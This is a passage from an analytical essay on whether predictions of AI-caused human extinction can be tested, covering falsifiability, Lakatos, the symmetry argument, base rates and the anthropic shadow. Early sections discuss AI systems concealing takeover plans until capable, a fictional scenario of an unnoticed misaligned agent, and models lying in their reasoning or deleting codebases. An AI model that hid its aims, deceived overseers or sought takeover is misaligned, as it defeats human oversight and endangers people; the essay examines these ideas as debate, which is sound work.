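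One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds it hard to believe that AI systems could hide their intentions every time while still failing at other tasks. But a system may also show no sign of planning a takeover because it has no such plan. S.K., a commenter who responded to the Mechanize essay, notes that no known AI model can survive without humans or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Clara Collier's review of the book, suggests that weaker systems might not even think about taking over, because such thoughts would not yet be useful to them. The harmless behavior of such a system tells us little about what it would do if it were able to take over.

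This weakens Barnett and colleagues' argument, since they say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would "most naturally predict" visible plotting in present systems. It also shows that the theory is loosely stated. If its defenders expect no plotting from weak systems, they should say how capable a system must be, and what opportunities it must have, before they expect it to plot.

The prior still needs a separate justification, and counting possible goals does not provide one. There may be more strange reasons to bake cookies than ordinary ones, but most people who bake them have ordinary reasons. For AI systems, the prior should depend on how strongly training favours the intended goals over the others.

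Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing training with evolution, which produced creatures with unexpected desires. Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is misleading. Evolution can change only an organism's genes, which contain none of what the organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train AI systems, directly adjusts every number in the system. They consider this closer to how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. replies that people are also taught that extramarital sex is wrong, and some of them have affairs anyway. The two examples are compatible, because a person can sincerely hold a value and still act against it when tempted, but the warning is about how AI systems will act.

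### Is there time to learn in between?

Barnett and colleagues also question the sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down or control but can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. People could then observe problems and correct them, as they could if genetic engineering made humans cleverer over many generations. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

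In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant retells the story of Bob with a series of Bobs. They would work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as the mayor of a real town and the ruler of a province, instead of going straight from mock dictator to real one. If later Bobs were going to betray everyone, the participant would expect earlier ones to cause several increasingly large failures. People might explain these failures away and die anyway, but they would have had many chances to prevent it.

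Collier draws a similar conclusion, writing that if AI improves continuously, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." *Contra Collier on IABIED* disagrees, arguing that failures with weaker systems would give people practice on related and probably easier problems, but the first system able to take over the world would still have to be safe the first time. Similarly, if astronomers discovered a killer asteroid with time for only one attempt at deflecting it, that attempt would have to succeed, even though earlier space missions had taught us a lot.

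Both sides accept that work on weaker systems can teach us something, but they disagree about how much of it will still hold when systems become dangerous. One gradualist remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions needn't matter. A defender of the gap answers that, however smooth the path, at some point people can no longer learn from failure because it kills them. A smooth path lets people check how well their methods hold up through a series of smaller changes, but they can't rehearse the last change, to a system that could defeat them.

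S.K. uses the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast, to show how gradual improvement might miss the problem. In the scenario, a company develops a series of increasingly capable AI agents. The third is misaligned, but nobody notices because the researchers can't read its reasoning. They discover the danger only with the fourth, if at all. Because the scenario is fiction, it can show that such a failure is conceivable but not how likely it is.

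These disagreements suggest some intermediate predictions. One participant sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares names two results that would change their own expectations. The first is near-zero failure rates on safety tasks within a model's abilities, so that the model almost never lies in its written reasoning, for instance, or deletes a whole codebase. The second is a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Probably neither result would change this person's overall view, which also rests on worries about how people and institutions respond to warning signs. That is reasonable for a view with several parts, as long as its holder can say which results *together* would be enough to change it.

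A falling failure rate is ambiguous, though, since developers may have removed bad behaviour or only the visible signs of it. A fairer trial would choose a safety method in advance, apply it unchanged to a series of more capable systems, and record the results before anyone made repairs. Gradualists should expect the method to keep working or to fail in ways people notice early. Those who expect a sharp break should say which abilities would make it fail. The trial couldn't give a system a real chance to take over, but it could show whether either side understands how safety methods carry over from one system to the next.

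### When a theory keeps changing its story

Another objection is that the warning never depends on any particular route to catastrophe. If critics find flaws in the story of Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI would find some other way. They say as much in the book, where they mention that thousands of superhuman AIs might be waiting for the right moment to strike, and add that the many possible futures "all lead to the same place" once such a story begins. In an earlier essay, *Disjunctions, antipredictions, etc*, Yudkowsky recommends imagining several ways the future could go rather than relying on one prediction.

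It can be reasonable to keep predicting catastrophe after one route to it has been ruled out. A fire inspector may warn that an old theatre will probably burn down because of its wiring, its stage lamps or its kitchen. If the owner replaces the wiring, the other two dangers remain, but the inspector should be less worried. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Closing one route lowers it to 34%. If the inspector named a new danger after every repair and never lowered her estimate, the owner would have good reason to stop listening to her.

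Nearly all the routes to catastrophe in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument start from an AI system with aims that conflict with ours. Evidence that training reliably produces the intended aims would therefore count against most of those routes at once, whereas a flaw in one story about a pandemic affects only that story. Critics who want to test the theory will learn more by examining the shared assumption of conflicting aims than by examining individual stories.

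The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell reasonable changes to a theory from evasions. He judged *research programmes*, meaning series of theories that share a core. Supporters won't give up the core, and they protect it by changing other assumptions. A programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain what people already know. Adding an unseen planet, Neptune, to save Newton's theory was progressive, because it led to a prediction of where the planet would be, and Galle found it there. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in an advanced industrial country, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after the fact.

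When Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "only ever explains data after the fact," they are in effect calling it degenerating. The role of the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, is a useful test of this charge. MIRI discussed the idea for years, and Collier says that it is a key part of MIRI's case but that the book barely defends it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the core argument never needed it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the Sable story so that vast superintelligence appears only after humanity has lost control.

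Dropping an assumption that an argument doesn't need is legitimate, but it makes the theory compatible with more possible futures and so harder to refute. By Lakatos's standard, the change would be progressive if the slower version of the theory predicted something new about the years before the danger. For example, it might predict that safety methods that work on one generation of AI systems will often fail on the next, in ways that developers did not foresee. If those failures came at roughly the predicted rate, the theory would gain support. If each generation were easier to control than the last, and the theory's supporters kept replying that the real test was still to come, the theory would be degenerating.

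Barnett and colleagues' own view should meet the same standard. They explain the six kinds of misbehaviour after the fact, as human behaviour that AI systems have copied. Their claim that gradual improvement makes AI safer implies that developers will keep finding and correcting problems even when AI systems can sometimes resist control. To make this prediction a real test of their view, they would have to say which failures, and how many, would change their minds.

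## Are predictions of safety just as hard to test?

Defenders of the warning can ask Barnett and colleagues how anyone could check their own expectation that AI will turn out well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, developed this reply into a *symmetry argument*, which holds that if nobody can test predictions of catastrophe, nobody can test predictions of safety either.

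### The dog in the burning room

Kokotajlo made the argument in the discussion of *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a proposal that OpenAI publicly commit to a testable claim about its ability to control AI. The commenter 1a3orn replied that people worried about catastrophe could make testable claims without OpenAI's help. 1a3orn was thinking mainly of MIRI, and described it as putting the chance of doom above 99% based on a deep insight into intelligence. Like Barnett, 1a3orn thought that a model that justifies such confidence in doom should also predict something about the years before it.

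Kokotajlo answered with the example of a dog in a burning room. Suppose Emma says that the fire will grow and kill the dog, Felix says that it will go out, and Grace says that it will grow but the dog will somehow survive. As the room gets hotter and brighter, the evidence favors Emma over Felix. But Emma and Grace both expected the fire to grow, so the evidence doesn't yet favor either of them over the other. Grace can't hold this lack of evidence against Emma, because her own prediction has the same problem.

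The argument is that whether a theory is falsifiable depends on which rival we compare it with. If two theories lead us to expect the same observations for now, nothing we observe now can favour one over the other. The complaint that one is untestable against the other therefore applies to both.

Suppose a bystander gives Felix a 60% chance of being right, and Emma and Grace 20% each. When the fire grows, Felix is proved wrong, and Emma and Grace now have a 50% chance each. The bystander should raise their estimate of the dog's chance of dying from 20% to 50%, even though the growing fire is not evidence for either woman's prediction over the other's.

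Kokotajlo thinks something similar has happened with AI. He says that about a decade earlier, people worried about catastrophe predicted that AI with general abilities would arrive within our lifetimes, that it would be a single system acting as an agent, and that companies and nations would race to build it at the expense of safety. Many people disagreed then. He complains that they now accept that such AI is coming but call the rest of the warning unfalsifiable.

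His complaint is fair against anyone who forgets that they once held Felix's view. But the early predictions don't support Emma's view over Grace's, and people who expected catastrophe weren't the only ones who made them. Another commenter credited the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with making most of them in the 1990s, and Kokotajlo agreed that both deserve more credit for their forecasts than Yudkowsky does. Kurzweil expected powerful AI to be wonderful for humanity, so his success as a forecaster shows that the arrival of powerful AI is little evidence of what it will do to us.

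### The asteroid and the wrath of God

1a3orn was not persuaded and gave two counterexamples. If someone predicted doom by asteroid, we would want them to say where in the sky to look before we moved society into underground bunkers. If someone predicted a supernatural doom, we would want miracles or other signs before we began doing penance. 1a3orn added that people who didn't insist on such evidence in the past would have needlessly sold all their possessions. Kokotajlo replied that the crux is whether AI is more like the fire or more like the supernatural doom.

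The symmetry argument applies to the prophet and the sceptic, who both expect ordinary days up to the prophesied end, but not to the astronomers, who can look for the asteroid when they disagree about an impact. We are still right to side with the sceptic. Since no earlier observation could favour either one, our reason has to be that the prophecy was very improbable from the start. 1a3orn similarly describes the demand for signs as basically a prior against theories of doom that happen to predict nothing before the doom.

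Kokotajlo thinks such ties are unavoidable because evidence *underdetermines* theory, meaning that more than one theory always fits the observations made so far. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about a financier named Bernie Bankman who has been giving people money. Bankman's defender says that people have observed a generous man, and that talk of hidden greed is elaborate theory. A character called the Epistemologist replies that both sides agree about how Bankman has behaved, and that "He is honest" is also a theory about something nobody has observed.

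That is correct, but in a real case of suspected fraud an accountant could inspect the books, which the two theories predict would differ even though the payments are the same. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, it may only be because nobody has checked the evidence that would distinguish them. The proposal about OpenAI was an attempt to find such evidence for AI. It calls for a testable claim about controlling AI that would provide strong evidence on whether extreme measures are needed, that the public would notice, and that an AI company might still be willing to endorse. It leaves finding such a claim as an open problem.

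Some defenders of the warning deny that there is a tie. Duncan Sabien, who endorses Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writes that MIRI's core predictions about how present systems would be misaligned are coming true, including predictions about deception and hacking. Kokotajlo has said that MIRI's theory and its rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late. Both can be right only if Sabien is comparing MIRI with optimists who didn't expect these faults and Kokotajlo is comparing it with optimists who did. So a defender can't use Sabien's argument against a critic and also tell that critic that their two views can't be tested against each other.

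### Three theories about the colour of the sky

After discussing it with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo restated his position in the comments on MIRI's (2024) communications strategy, published that May. He wrote that calling a theory unfalsifiable is only shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some other theory, which is then equally unfalsifiable. People who use the word to dismiss the warning, he argued, should instead say that they found the warning improbable to begin with and expect no evidence that would change their minds.

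Martin Randall, another commenter, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. He imagined one theory implying that the sky is green, a second implying that it is not green, and a third implying that it could be either. Looking up will refute one of the first two but cannot refute the third, so only the third is unfalsifiable in the ordinary sense.

Kokotajlo answered that it depends on what we compare "could be either" with. Suppose "could be either" gives equal chances to a green sky and a sky of some other colour, while a rival theory says the sky must be blue. A blue sky is then at least twice as probable under the rival theory, so seeing one counts against "could be either" without contradicting it. He also thought the ordinary definition was too strict, because mainstream theories in cosmology give any experience at least a tiny probability, so no observation could strictly contradict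 them. Randall replied that cosmologists assume their experiences are not flukes of that sort.

Randall is right about the word. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) defines falsifiability as relative, as Kokotajlo wants, but the theory and the background it is compared with still can't change places. The background is a wider class of possible worlds that includes all those the theory allows. The theory is falsifiable relative to that class if some universal statement, such as "every raven is black", holds in all the theory's worlds but fails in at least one of the others.

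"Indistinguishable" is a better word for what Kokotajlo describes, and it is the term Randall prefers for theories that make the same predictions. Physicists ask, for example, whether any experiment could distinguish between interpretations of quantum mechanics. This relation really is symmetric, because if an observation is equally probable under two theories, the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever theory we put in the numerator.

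### The negation of a prediction

An observation that would contradict a claim would also establish the claim's negation. The negation of a falsifiable claim is therefore always verifiable, but it need not be falsifiable. The blog post *Falsificationism is false* uses life on other planets as an example. Finding life on one would refute "there is no life elsewhere" and verify its negation, "life exists elsewhere". But in an infinite universe, no finite search could refute "life exists elsewhere" or verify that there is none, because there would always be another planet to search.

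Many predictions about what AI can do have the same form as "life exists elsewhere". Randall extracted predictions from a 2007 MIRI blog post, such as that an AI can get money and can be charismatic. He thinks they have held up very well, but points out that they were never falsifiable, because even if the chatbots of 2025 had had no charisma, a later one still might.

The table applies this logic to four claims about extinction.

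| Claim | What would contradict it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never cause human extinction | AI killing everyone | nothing, while humanity survives |
| AI will one day cause human extinction | nothing, while humanity survives | AI killing everyone |
| AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100 | people being alive in 2101 | AI killing everyone by then |
| AI will not cause human extinction by the end of 2100 | AI killing everyone by then | people being alive in 2101 |

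"AI will never cause human extinction" is falsifiable, but no finite period of survival can establish it. After a thousand safe years, the catastrophe could still come in the next. (If something else killed everyone first, the claim would turn out to be true, which would be little comfort.)

If we count only observations that living people could make, the dated prediction of catastrophe is the only claim in the table that could be refuted, and the dated prediction of safety is the only one that could be confirmed. If a claim had to be refutable by human observers to be scientific, "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2100" would qualify and "AI will not kill everyone by the end of 2100" would not, but that is no reason to believe the first claim.

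Survival can still gradually support a prediction of safety, but how much depends on how soon disaster would be likely if the pessimists were right. Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence, and the pessimists' theory implies a 10% chance of extinction in each year that follows, while the rival theory implies none. Someone who initially gave the pessimists' theory a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 11% after twenty years of survival, and to about 0.5% after fifty. If the theory implied only a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, fifty years of survival should lower the same person's estimate to only about 49%.

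### When does "unfalsifiable" wrongly become "false"?

The AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík worried that people hear "unfalsifiable" and conclude "false". In *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect* he asked for examples of true theories that almost nobody doubts today, but that people in another time or place had no practical way to get evidence about, either by experiment or by formal analysis. What the theory described also had to be something that had never happened in that setting.

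Kovařík's best example was gravity, as seen by people who have lived their whole lives in an underground bunker. "Things just fall down" fits everything they see. Newton's theory that all masses attract each other is stranger and more complicated, and they seem to have no way to test it. A commenter pointed out that they could use the Cavendish experiment, which measures the tiny pull between heavy balls in a laboratory. Kovařík admitted that this partly undermined his example. It also shows how easily people can decide that a claim is untestable when they just haven't thought of a test. Another commenter suggested a separate category for claims that nobody has yet tried very hard to test.

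A better answer came from astronomy. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of sight, and astronomers will see only a single lump of matter. The hypothesis that there are billions of other galaxies will still be true, but they will have no way to test it.

The philosopher John Norton discusses atomic theory in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. For most of the theory's history, its supporters had to say that atoms were far too small to detect. Norton calls this a good reason for concern, but thinks it would have been clumsy to class atoms with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism. Early in the twentieth century, measurements of how tiny particles jitter in water convinced most of the remaining doubters that atoms exist.

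These examples show that an unfalsifiable idea can still be true. They don't show how often untestable ideas turn out to be true, because Kovařík asked only for true ones. A list of untestable ideas that were never borne out, including the spirits, would probably be much longer.

Kovařík later said that he should have asked when it is a mistake to treat unfalsifiability as *evidence against* a claim. He thinks that doing so often makes sense as a defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking. One commenter replied that it must be a mistake at least half the time, because if a claim is unfalsifiable then so is its negation, and the same fact can't be evidence against both. This is wrong if "unfalsifiable" is meant strictly, because the claim that there is life on other planets can't be falsified, but its negation can, by finding some. The reply does hold for claims that nobody can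 test in practice, because any observation that bears on a claim also bears on its negation.

Another commenter suggested that *high confidence* in a claim is suspicious when nobody can check the claim in practice. This seems to apply to optimists as well as pessimists. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% is as sure as someone who puts it at 99.9%, and neither can check before the decision is due.

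This rule is too broad, though. Almost everyone is sure that no demon will end the world next Tuesday, and nobody can check that in advance. We don't find this confidence suspicious, because the prior probability of such an event is very low. So we also have to ask what the confidence is based on.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of catastrophe on a theory of how AI systems come to have aims, so 1a3orn can reasonably ask what else the theory predicts. An optimist who is sure that training makes AI systems kind also has a theory, and should answer the same question. Other optimists rely on the past. Barnett, for instance, gives catastrophe a low prior because technological progress has not brought one so far. This argument requires him to explain why AI belongs with earlier technologies, but not to predict how AI minds will develop. One of his critics asked which law of nature guarantees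 that progress will not cause doom tomorrow if it hasn't yet. In any case, Barnett's estimate of under 20% isn't highly confident, and the demand for other predictions should mainly concern people whose estimates are near 0% or 100%.

### What symmetry leaves standing

Suppose Hugo gives the conditional warning a probability of 50% and Iris gives it 1%. The table shows the probability each should give it after various kinds of evidence, assuming that they agree on the likelihood ratio and that repeated observations are independent.

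| Evidence | Hugo | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 1% |
| Any number of observations with a ratio of 1 | 50% | 1% |
| One observation with a ratio of 5 | about 83% | about 5% |
| Four observations with a ratio of 5 | 99.8% | about 86% |
| One observation with a ratio of 1/5 | about 17% | 0.2% |

When the symmetry argument applies, Hugo and Iris are in the second row. They can watch AI systems for years and still disagree exactly as much as they did at the start. The argument shows only that neither can cite the other's lack of tests as a point in their own favour. It gives Iris no reason to move towards Hugo's view, and it doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally probable.

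One observation with a ratio of 5 still leaves them far apart, but four such observations would convince both that the warning is probably true. Until someone finds such evidence, they are arguing about their priors and which of them has to justify theirs.

### Who has to prove what?

One participant in the discussion of *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* argues that the burden of proof depends on the strength of the claim. Anyone who says that AI is 90% likely to kill us has to prove it. But the participant says most people who want to slow AI down claim only that the chance is at least 5%, or that nobody knows. Anyone who rejects this weaker claim has to prove their case, and the participant doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to do so.

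There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and a society that acted on every such prediction would do itself great harm. Stopping AI would also mean giving up its benefits. Barnett expects AI to reduce deaths and raise living standards enormously, and thinks that without it most people alive today would probably die in a much poorer world than they could have had. If he is right, those who want to stop AI are asking others to forgo a great deal, and should have strong reasons.

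One reason to put the burden of proof on the builders is that extinction can't be undone. We already expect a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, rather than asking patients to prove that it is dangerous. One of Barnett's critics adds that if nobody can describe a solution to a hard problem, that is strong evidence that we don't have one, while being unable to describe a danger precisely is only weak evidence that there is none, because a danger can kill people who don't understand it.

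These arguments are mostly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Criminal courts presume defendants are innocent because lawmakers consider it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The presumption would make sense even if most defendants were guilty. Similarly, someone can think AI companies should have to prove safety and still believe catastrophe is unlikely.

As a rule about *belief*, assigning the burden of proof according to the strength of each claim is fairer than giving it all to one side, but the rule depends heavily on the figure of 5%. People could say "at least 5%" about many imaginable disasters and then wait for others to disprove it. The participant who proposed the rule accepts this and recommends taking each such danger seriously until we understand it. After scientists learned that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, governments paid for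 searches of the sky rather than forcing people underground, and the risk turned out to be small.

That approach works when investigation brings clarity. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He says it can be reasonable, on first hearing of such a risk, to give it something like a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by default. If we could then find out the truth, we should expect to be reassured nine times out of ten, but if we can't, our estimate stays at 10%. A risk may therefore rank high partly because nobody has been able to investigate it properly.

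## If nobody can foresee the outcome, what follows?

Research may not show how dangerous advanced AI is before somebody builds it. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee what such a powerful technology will do, and that we should go ahead with it anyway. His critics reply that not knowing about a danger is no reason to feel safe.

### Radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023), in a blog essay titled *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras had any real idea of what those technologies would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen suggests that it played a part in Europe's wars of religion. He would still choose to have printing. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical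 technology, though imperfectly, but nobody is good at predicting its medium- or long-term effects.

He also explains why thoughtful people might reason their way to expecting a catastrophe. Destruction is easier to describe than the many ways billions of people might adapt to a new technology and how those changes would fit together. Someone in 1800 who learned that most farm jobs would disappear could easily have pictured mass starvation, but could hardly have imagined that people would work as physiotherapists and software testers instead. Cowen thinks that the longer people reason about such a future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become.

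Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including existential catastrophe, as possible but unlikely. He does not oppose safety research and has funded some of it.

He expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they have no idea whether it can land safely. He answers that staying on the ground, by refusing AI, is not an option. For most of his readers' lives, America dominated much of the world and no truly radical technology arrived, and he thinks this unusual period is ending anyway. A society that refused AI would still face an unpredictable future, and might get nothing in return. He also thinks China could take the lead if America waited, and he considers an international agreement unachievable.

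Cowen's explanation of pessimism is plausible, but a warning isn't wrong just because the disaster is easy to describe. An engineer can explain in one sentence why a bridge will collapse, even though a full explanation of why bridges stay up would take a book. We trust the engineer's warning because it rests on well-tested theory. Predictions about superintelligence have no such theory behind them, so Cowen's suspicion applies more strongly to them.

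He also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-term forecast, and he is confident that governments won't cooperate. If we can't predict the consequences of AI, that counts against his optimism too.

### The charge of a fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to infer "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea how this could go." Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he agreed that things would probably turn out well, but he denied that our ignorance is a reason to think so.

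He said that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and offered three reconstructions:

1. Very few things threaten to kill all of humanity, so we should start from a very low probability. Because the situation is so uncertain, nobody has an argument strong enough to raise it.
2. There are perhaps a hundred ways the future could go, and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is about 1%.
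3. Nobody can prove that AI will kill us, so we should treat the chance as zero.

Alexander answers the third with an example from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. Doctors looked for studies of whether the virus could pass between people, found none, and told the public there was no evidence that it could, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't. When nobody has studied the question, the absence of evidence is about equally probable whether or not the virus spreads, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

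The third reconstruction is also the least fair to Cowen, who calls catastrophe distant rather than impossible. The other two are closer to what he wrote, and whether they succeed depends on how we choose past cases and count possible futures. Alexander also objects that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and that Cowen never says which. This objection is hard to answer, and the difference matters because a 1% risk might justify going ahead where a 33% risk would not.

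In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that Cowen had been agnostic about AI before. About a year earlier, by Aschenbrenner's account, others suggested that AI with human-level general abilities might arrive soon, and Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and that nobody could predict this. AI then advanced quickly, and Cowen changed his mind. Aschenbrenner adds that many who foresaw this progress now worry about controlling the results.

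The example shows that some forecasts about AI were possible. As with Kurzweil's forecasts, though, predicting progress correctly doesn't mean a forecaster is right about the danger.

### Is standing still an option?

Aschenbrenner agrees with Cowen that we are "taking the plunge", but he denies that the only alternative is to stand still. He compares the argument to the COVID-19 debate, in which some people wanted permanent lockdowns and others wanted no precautions. Both camps overlooked a better policy: developing vaccines as fast as possible while people wore masks. For AI, he proposes a very large research effort to make systems follow their operators' commands, with independent auditors who test powerful models before companies release them.

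According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that the replies by Alexander and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered no historical analysis and didn't address China. Aschenbrenner tries to do both. He thinks America must stay ahead of China, but he also recalls how close false alarms came to starting a nuclear war, and argues that whoever builds such a powerful technology must be able to control it.

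A weaker version of Cowen's point holds. Stopping AI would not keep the world as it is, since pandemics, wars and new inventions would still change it. But that leaves many choices about how fast to build AI and with what safeguards. One critic replies to Cowen's plane comparison that people who will have to fly eventually can still work on air safety first.

Because the world won't stand still while we wait, we should also count the risks of waiting. If other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove them, a ten-year delay would add about a 1% chance of extinction. If survival were all that mattered, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction from AI by more than one percentage point. Cowen is right that doing nothing has risks too, but comparing the two sets of risks requires the kind of estimate that he says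 nobody can make.

### Inventions, species and prophecies

The first reconstruction of Cowen's argument starts from a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. Alexander shows how much the base rate depends on which class is chosen. Someone could say that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. Someone else could say that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, starting with the first humans who followed the australopithecines, and that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time.

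A third class consists of failed predictions of doom. Ben Landau-Taylor traces their history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War, when many people expected new weapons to do it. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attacks. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor says is roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War three centuries earlier. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, a nuclear winter and global warming. He thinks people usually lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened after twenty or thirty years.

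An old formula, Laplace's *rule of succession*, turns such counts into estimates. It adds one imaginary case of each kind, so that a short run of identical results never produces complete certainty:

estimated probability = (catastrophes + 1) / (cases + 2)

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | about 1% |
| Species with a more intelligent successor | 12 | 12 | about 93% |
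| Popular fears of technological doom before AI | 7 | 0 | about 11% |

The formula is the same in each row, and the answers run from 1% to 93%.

Each class also has its own faults. The class of a hundred inventions, for example, groups spectacles with nuclear weapons, and none of the inventions in it could make plans. If the important fact about AI is that it may act on its own aims, the record of tools without aims is a weak guide.

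Alexander's argument relies on a firmer count of species than researchers have. Palaeoanthropologists disagree about how many human species there were and which descended from which, so a dozen replacements is a guess. Fossils from Kenya indicate that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for several hundred thousand years, which doesn't look like a quick extermination. Some earlier species may have evolved into later ones. The Neanderthals did disappear after modern humans reached Europe, but researchers disagree about how much climate and small numbers contributed, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Only one human species is left, but no earlier species designed its successor, and it isn't established that cleverer species killed off the others every time.

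The third class mixes different kinds of prediction. Many of those who gave the warnings expected civilisation to collapse rather than humanity to go extinct. Some of the dangers, such as nuclear war, are still with us, so it is too early to count those fears as mistaken. Other warnings may have prompted people to remove the danger. Landau-Taylor himself says that rich countries cleaned up industrial pollution in the 1970s by requiring new equipment, which makes the fear of pollution more like the Year 2000 problem, a real fault that people fixed, than a false prophecy.

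Landau-Taylor says that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that we should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He doesn't claim that past failed predictions refute the warning about AI. His history is better evidence about what the public wants to hear than about the risk from AI. If the public has wanted stories of technological doom for a century, the popularity of such a story is little evidence of whether it is true.

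### Why the choice of class won't go away

Insurers face the same difficulty with ordinary people. A fifty-year-old woman may both smoke and run marathons. Smokers as a class have a high death rate, while marathon runners have a low one. A narrower class would resemble her more closely but contain less evidence. An insurer might find only a handful of smokers who run marathons, and adding her job and family history would leave her as the only member of the class.

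In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that a version of this problem arises for every account of probability that is informative enough to guide our reasoning and decisions. That includes accounts that treat a probability as a degree of belief, as well as those that define it as a frequency. The other accounts escape the problem by putting almost no limits on what anyone may believe.

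Hájek answers in part that every probability is conditional. The woman has a chance of dying this year given that she smokes, and another given that she smokes and runs, but she has no unconditional chance. He concedes that this leaves her with the practical problem of deciding which number to act on.

For AI, then, people who call their P(doom) a personal judgement still have to choose a reference class. Those who start from inventions should explain why intelligence makes no important difference, while those who start from extinct species should explain why a machine trained by engineers would compete with us as a rival species might. Both explanations concern the aims that AI systems will have, so using base rates doesn't avoid the dispute about those aims.

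### "We have always survived"

Another argument from the past is that humanity has survived every danger so far. This record is subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only surviving observers can collect the evidence. If an asteroid had killed all our ancestors, nobody would be here to find the crater. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate dangers from the historical record therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers.

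In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas quotes a very strong version of this claim from Tegmark and Bostrom. They argue that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, which is the age of the Earth, we can't rule out with 99% confidence, from our own existence, that some disaster sterilises a typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. However common such disasters were, anyone able to ask about them would live in a place that had escaped them.

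Thomas thinks this is wrong. He imagines a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Jack, who lives there after many generations, counts the past eruptions and wants to know how probable eruptions are.

Jack's record is distorted. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 20% per generation, and half of all eruptions cause extinction. Each generation then has an 80% chance of no eruption, a 10% chance of an eruption that life survives, and a 10% chance of extinction. On planets that still have life, only one generation in nine (10% out of 90%) has seen an eruption. Survivors who estimated the rate from their records would therefore get 11%, when the true rate is 20%.

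But planets with few eruptions are also more likely to have survivors, so Jack's existence is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out. If the chance of an eruption is P and life survives each one with probability q, the probability of a particular history with k survived eruptions in n generations is:

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × q^k

The last factor, q^k, doesn't depend on P, so it cancels when Jack compares two values of P. His history of one eruption in ten generations is 1.44 times as probable if P is 10% as if P is 20%, however deadly eruptions are. He can therefore use the observed frequency of eruptions just as he would use the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses.

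The main question is whether Jack may count his own existence as evidence. Thomas illustrates this with the Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat it, the fact that none of them died young of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because he chose them for being alive. If he randomly picks ten young people who eat it and they all reach a hundred, that is good evidence for the diet. Believers in the anthropic shadow in effect treat humanity like the first group. Thomas says our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could hardly have had different evidence.

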